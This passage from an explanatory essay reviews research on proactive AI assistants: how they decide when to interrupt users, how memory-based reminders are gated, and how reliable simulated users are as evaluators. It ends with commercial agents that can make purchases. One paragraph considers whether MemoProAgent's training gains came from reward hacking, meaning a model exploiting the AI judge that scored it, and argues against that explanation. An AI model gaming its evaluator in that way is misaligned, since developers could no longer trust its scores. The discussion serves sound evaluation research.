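Suppose an assistant is right to speak to a user at 1% of all moments, but was right to speak at the start of breakfast on 3 of 4 days. The estimate for breakfast is 47%, well below the raw 75%, because four days is little evidence. If it was right on 9 of 12 days, the estimate is 62%. Dividing each estimate by its uncertainty gives scores of about 2.6 and 5.1, so the moment with 12 days of evidence counts almost twice as much.

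EOPA avoids speaking at unfamiliar moments, whereas LinUCB, the algorithm that chose Yahoo's news articles, added a bonus for uncertainty. EOPA can still learn about the moments it avoids because it gets feedback at every step, even when it stays silent. In a product where users react only to messages, an assistant that followed the same rule might never learn that a moment when it stayed silent was a good time to speak.

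The feedback in the experiment came from labels that a large language model had prepared in advance. The model read the preferences of Kim and colleagues' 32 simulated people and chose when an assistant should speak. It picked 1,814 of 160,632 moments (1.1%), or about four a day. An assistant that never spoke would therefore be right 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for EOPA.

EOPA had an F1 score of 30.5%, compared with 10.7% for the next best alternative. It found 41% of the moments labelled as right for interrupting, and 25% of its interruptions came at one of them. Counting interruptions up to five minutes early or late as correct raised its F1 score only to 33.5%.

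Wang and colleagues also tested Kim and colleagues' training method on a smaller language model than the original. Only 1.4% of the resulting assistant's interruptions came at the right moment, barely better than the 1.1% expected from speaking at random. The two studies scored timing differently, so this doesn't prove that the original assistant was as bad, but it suggests that a lenient simulated user can give a high score to an assistant with poor timing.

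EOPA still worked fairly well when feedback was missing. Its F1 score fell to 25.6% when the researchers discarded half of the feedback and to 13.4% when they discarded three quarters. But the remaining quarter was still about 90 answers a day, and the researchers discarded answers at random. Real users answer far less often, and whether they answer can depend on what they thought of the message.

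### Accurate reminders that nobody needs

*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an assistant with a long memory of its user can choose, from the many true things it could say, the few that justify an interruption. In one example, someone wearing smart glasses finished their last bottle of sparkling water yesterday. A reminder is useful when they pass the sparkling water in a shop, but not while they are still in class or after they have finished shopping.

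The researchers paired short videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint with an artificial diary covering about a year. The entries that justified a reminder made up only 0.19% of the diary on average. An assistant passed a clip only if it spoke exactly once, at the right time and with the right content. Repeating a correct reminder counted as a failure because the second one interrupted the user unnecessarily.

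They first tested memory and timing separately with GPT-5.3-Chat. They gave the model the timing by supplying the memory only while a reminder was appropriate.

| Clips passed | Timing given | Model chooses the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Right memory given | 96% | 38% |
| Model has to rely on a search | 15% | 8% |

The model could write a suitable reminder almost every time, but it struggled to find the relevant memory and to judge when to mention it. MemoProAgent addresses both problems in four steps:

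1. The language model names the objects the user is looking at.
2. A search finds related events and lasting facts about the user. The memory store marks unresolved matters, such as something the user still intends to buy.
3. A *gate*, which is a separate call to a language model, discards memories that are accurate but don't justify an interruption. It condenses the rest into one piece of evidence, or passes on nothing.
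4. The first model looks at the evidence, the scene and its own earlier messages, and either writes a reminder or stays silent.

This worked without training, and the researchers then added reinforcement learning. As in the table of four assistants, the model earns +1 for a correct silence, +1 for a good reminder at the right time and −1 for anything else, including a repeated reminder. The model makes four attempts for each moment, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

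This reward implies a threshold like Horvitz's. Let *p* be the chance that the user needs a reminder now, and *q* the chance that the model's reminder will be good if so. Speaking earns 2pq − 1 on average and silence earns 1 − 2p, so the model should speak when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + q)

The threshold is 50% if the model always writes good reminders and 62.5% if only 60% of them are good. The same threshold applies to a reminder about sparkling water and one about a safety hazard, although missing the hazard could be far worse. A designer could correct this by penalising missed serious needs more heavily.

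The results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, were:

| | Ordinary search | MemoProAgent, untrained | MemoProAgent, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips passed | 7.0% | 37.5% | 42.4% |
| At least one correct reminder | 42.5% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Spoke more than once | 67.5% | 22.3% | 13.5% |
| Spoke when nothing was needed | 77.3% | 15.3% | 14.0% |

For the last row, the researchers used 150 separate clips and removed the relevant memory from the diary. In another test on 150 clips, removing the gate lowered the pass rate from 37.3% to 24.0%. Hiding the model's earlier messages lowered it to 8.0%, probably because the model no longer had a record that it had already spoken.

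Training mostly reduced repeated messages, which fell by more than a third, while the share of clips with a correct reminder stayed the same. That unchanged share also makes reward hacking a less likely explanation for the gain. The same AI judge assessed the reminders during training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge should have produced more reminders rated correct.

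The pass rate is still below half, and the test is easier than daily life in one respect. In the clips that call for a reminder, one is appropriate for about a third of the video on average, while Wang and colleagues' simulated users wanted to hear from the assistant at about 1% of moments. At its current false-alarm rate, the trained model would interrupt needlessly 14 times in 100 uneventful clips.

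### Can simulated users replace real ones?

All three training methods relied on language models to judge what users want. Kim and colleagues asked three graduate students to check their simulated ratings, and the students found 90.5% of them reasonable. But two people can give different reasonable ratings to the same interruption, so this check can't show that the simulated users resemble particular real ones.

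Xuan and colleagues tested the same assistant with three different language models playing the user:

| Simulated user | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

GPT-4.1 had also produced the training examples, so the assistant had probably learned to match the timing in GPT-4.1's examples. With Llama simulating the user, the assistant had its worst timing and its best quality rating. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about this assistant by changing the simulator or the measure.

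Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, compared simulated behaviour with more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. They counted a user as needing help whenever the user turned to an AI tool. Real requests came in bursts separated by long gaps. On a scale where 0 means random timing and 1 means extremely uneven timing, the timing of people's requests scored 0.79, compared with 0.17 for a language model choosing from the same possible moments.

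The difference between real and simulated behaviour may matter for training. Without further training, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights recognised whether the user needed help 57.3% of the time. Training on 741 real examples raised this to 74.0%, while training on the same amount of synthetic data raised it to only 62.1%.

Even 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because the trained model seems to have offered help at nearly half of the moments when people did not seek it. This estimate assumes that people sought help at about half of the test moments, as the scores suggest. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult moments, so the rate of unsought offers might be lower on an ordinary day.

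Turning to an AI is also an imperfect sign of wanting a proactive assistant. Someone already typing a question may gain little from an offer of help. A reminder would do more for someone who has overlooked a deadline, but that person won't ask about it, so these records would show no need at that moment.

ProAgent (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses smart glasses and a phone to offer help such as bus times and price comparisons. Twenty people recorded 92 hours of daily life, marked when they would have wanted help, and later rated the assistance that ProAgent generated from the recordings. About 85% were satisfied and willing to use it every day, 75% found the content useful, and 75% said it wasn't intrusive (the other 25% were neutral).

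These ratings are encouraging, but participants didn't have to stop what they were doing to read the messages, so the study provides little evidence about how disruptive the interruptions would be. Participants also accepted some help that they hadn't marked as needed, such as a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time. They may have overlooked a real need when marking the recordings, or they may have accepted a sensible suggestion that they would have ignored at work. Ratings of messages can't distinguish between these explanations.

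ProAgent also learns from spoken feedback. If a user says they don't care about buses at a certain stop, a language model writes a note that includes the location, and the system consults it the next time. These notes reduced false detections by 5.8%. Each note requires only one comment, whereas a reward model might need thousands of ratings.

Another part of ProAgent holds back a message if the user is only glancing at something, or if the message resembles a recent one. Without this check, the number of reminders nearly doubled, but the F1 score hardly changed. One likely reason is that a message counted as correct if it fell within a period the user had marked, even if it repeated an earlier one. Zeng and colleagues' stricter test would have caught the repeats.

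Xuan and colleagues also tested their assistant on 34 people, using illustrated stories about everyday situations. Participants chose its personalised responses over ordinary ones 62% of the time, although the responses were personalised for simulated people whose preferences the participants hadn't seen. In a second test, participants whose assistant adapted to their feedback reported more trust and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same, but each group had only about 11 people, too few for a reliable comparison.

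Simulated users are therefore useful for teaching an assistant basic politeness before real people use it, and for finding obvious failures with little effort. They are a weak basis for deciding how often to interrupt, because different simulators give different results about timing and none of them reproduces the loss of concentration that an interruption can cause.

### Pulse, Dots and Muse

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 and retired in June 2026, avoided most of the timing problem by delivering its cards each morning. It still had to choose what to put on them. Users could rate the cards with a thumbs up or down, but only their written requests for the next day let them ask for information that Pulse had left out.

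OpenAI's newer personal agents, called Dots, can also act without waiting for a request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive plans in September 2026 and, on 2 December, opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

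An unwanted purchase harms the user much more than an unwanted card. By Horvitz's rule, if a wrong purchase does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an agent should buy only when it is at least 90% sure. If it is less sure, it can ask first, but questions interrupt people too. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study often disliked general questions about whether they needed help, and preferred concrete information such as a discount or an arrival time. So a question that names the item and its price might bother users less.
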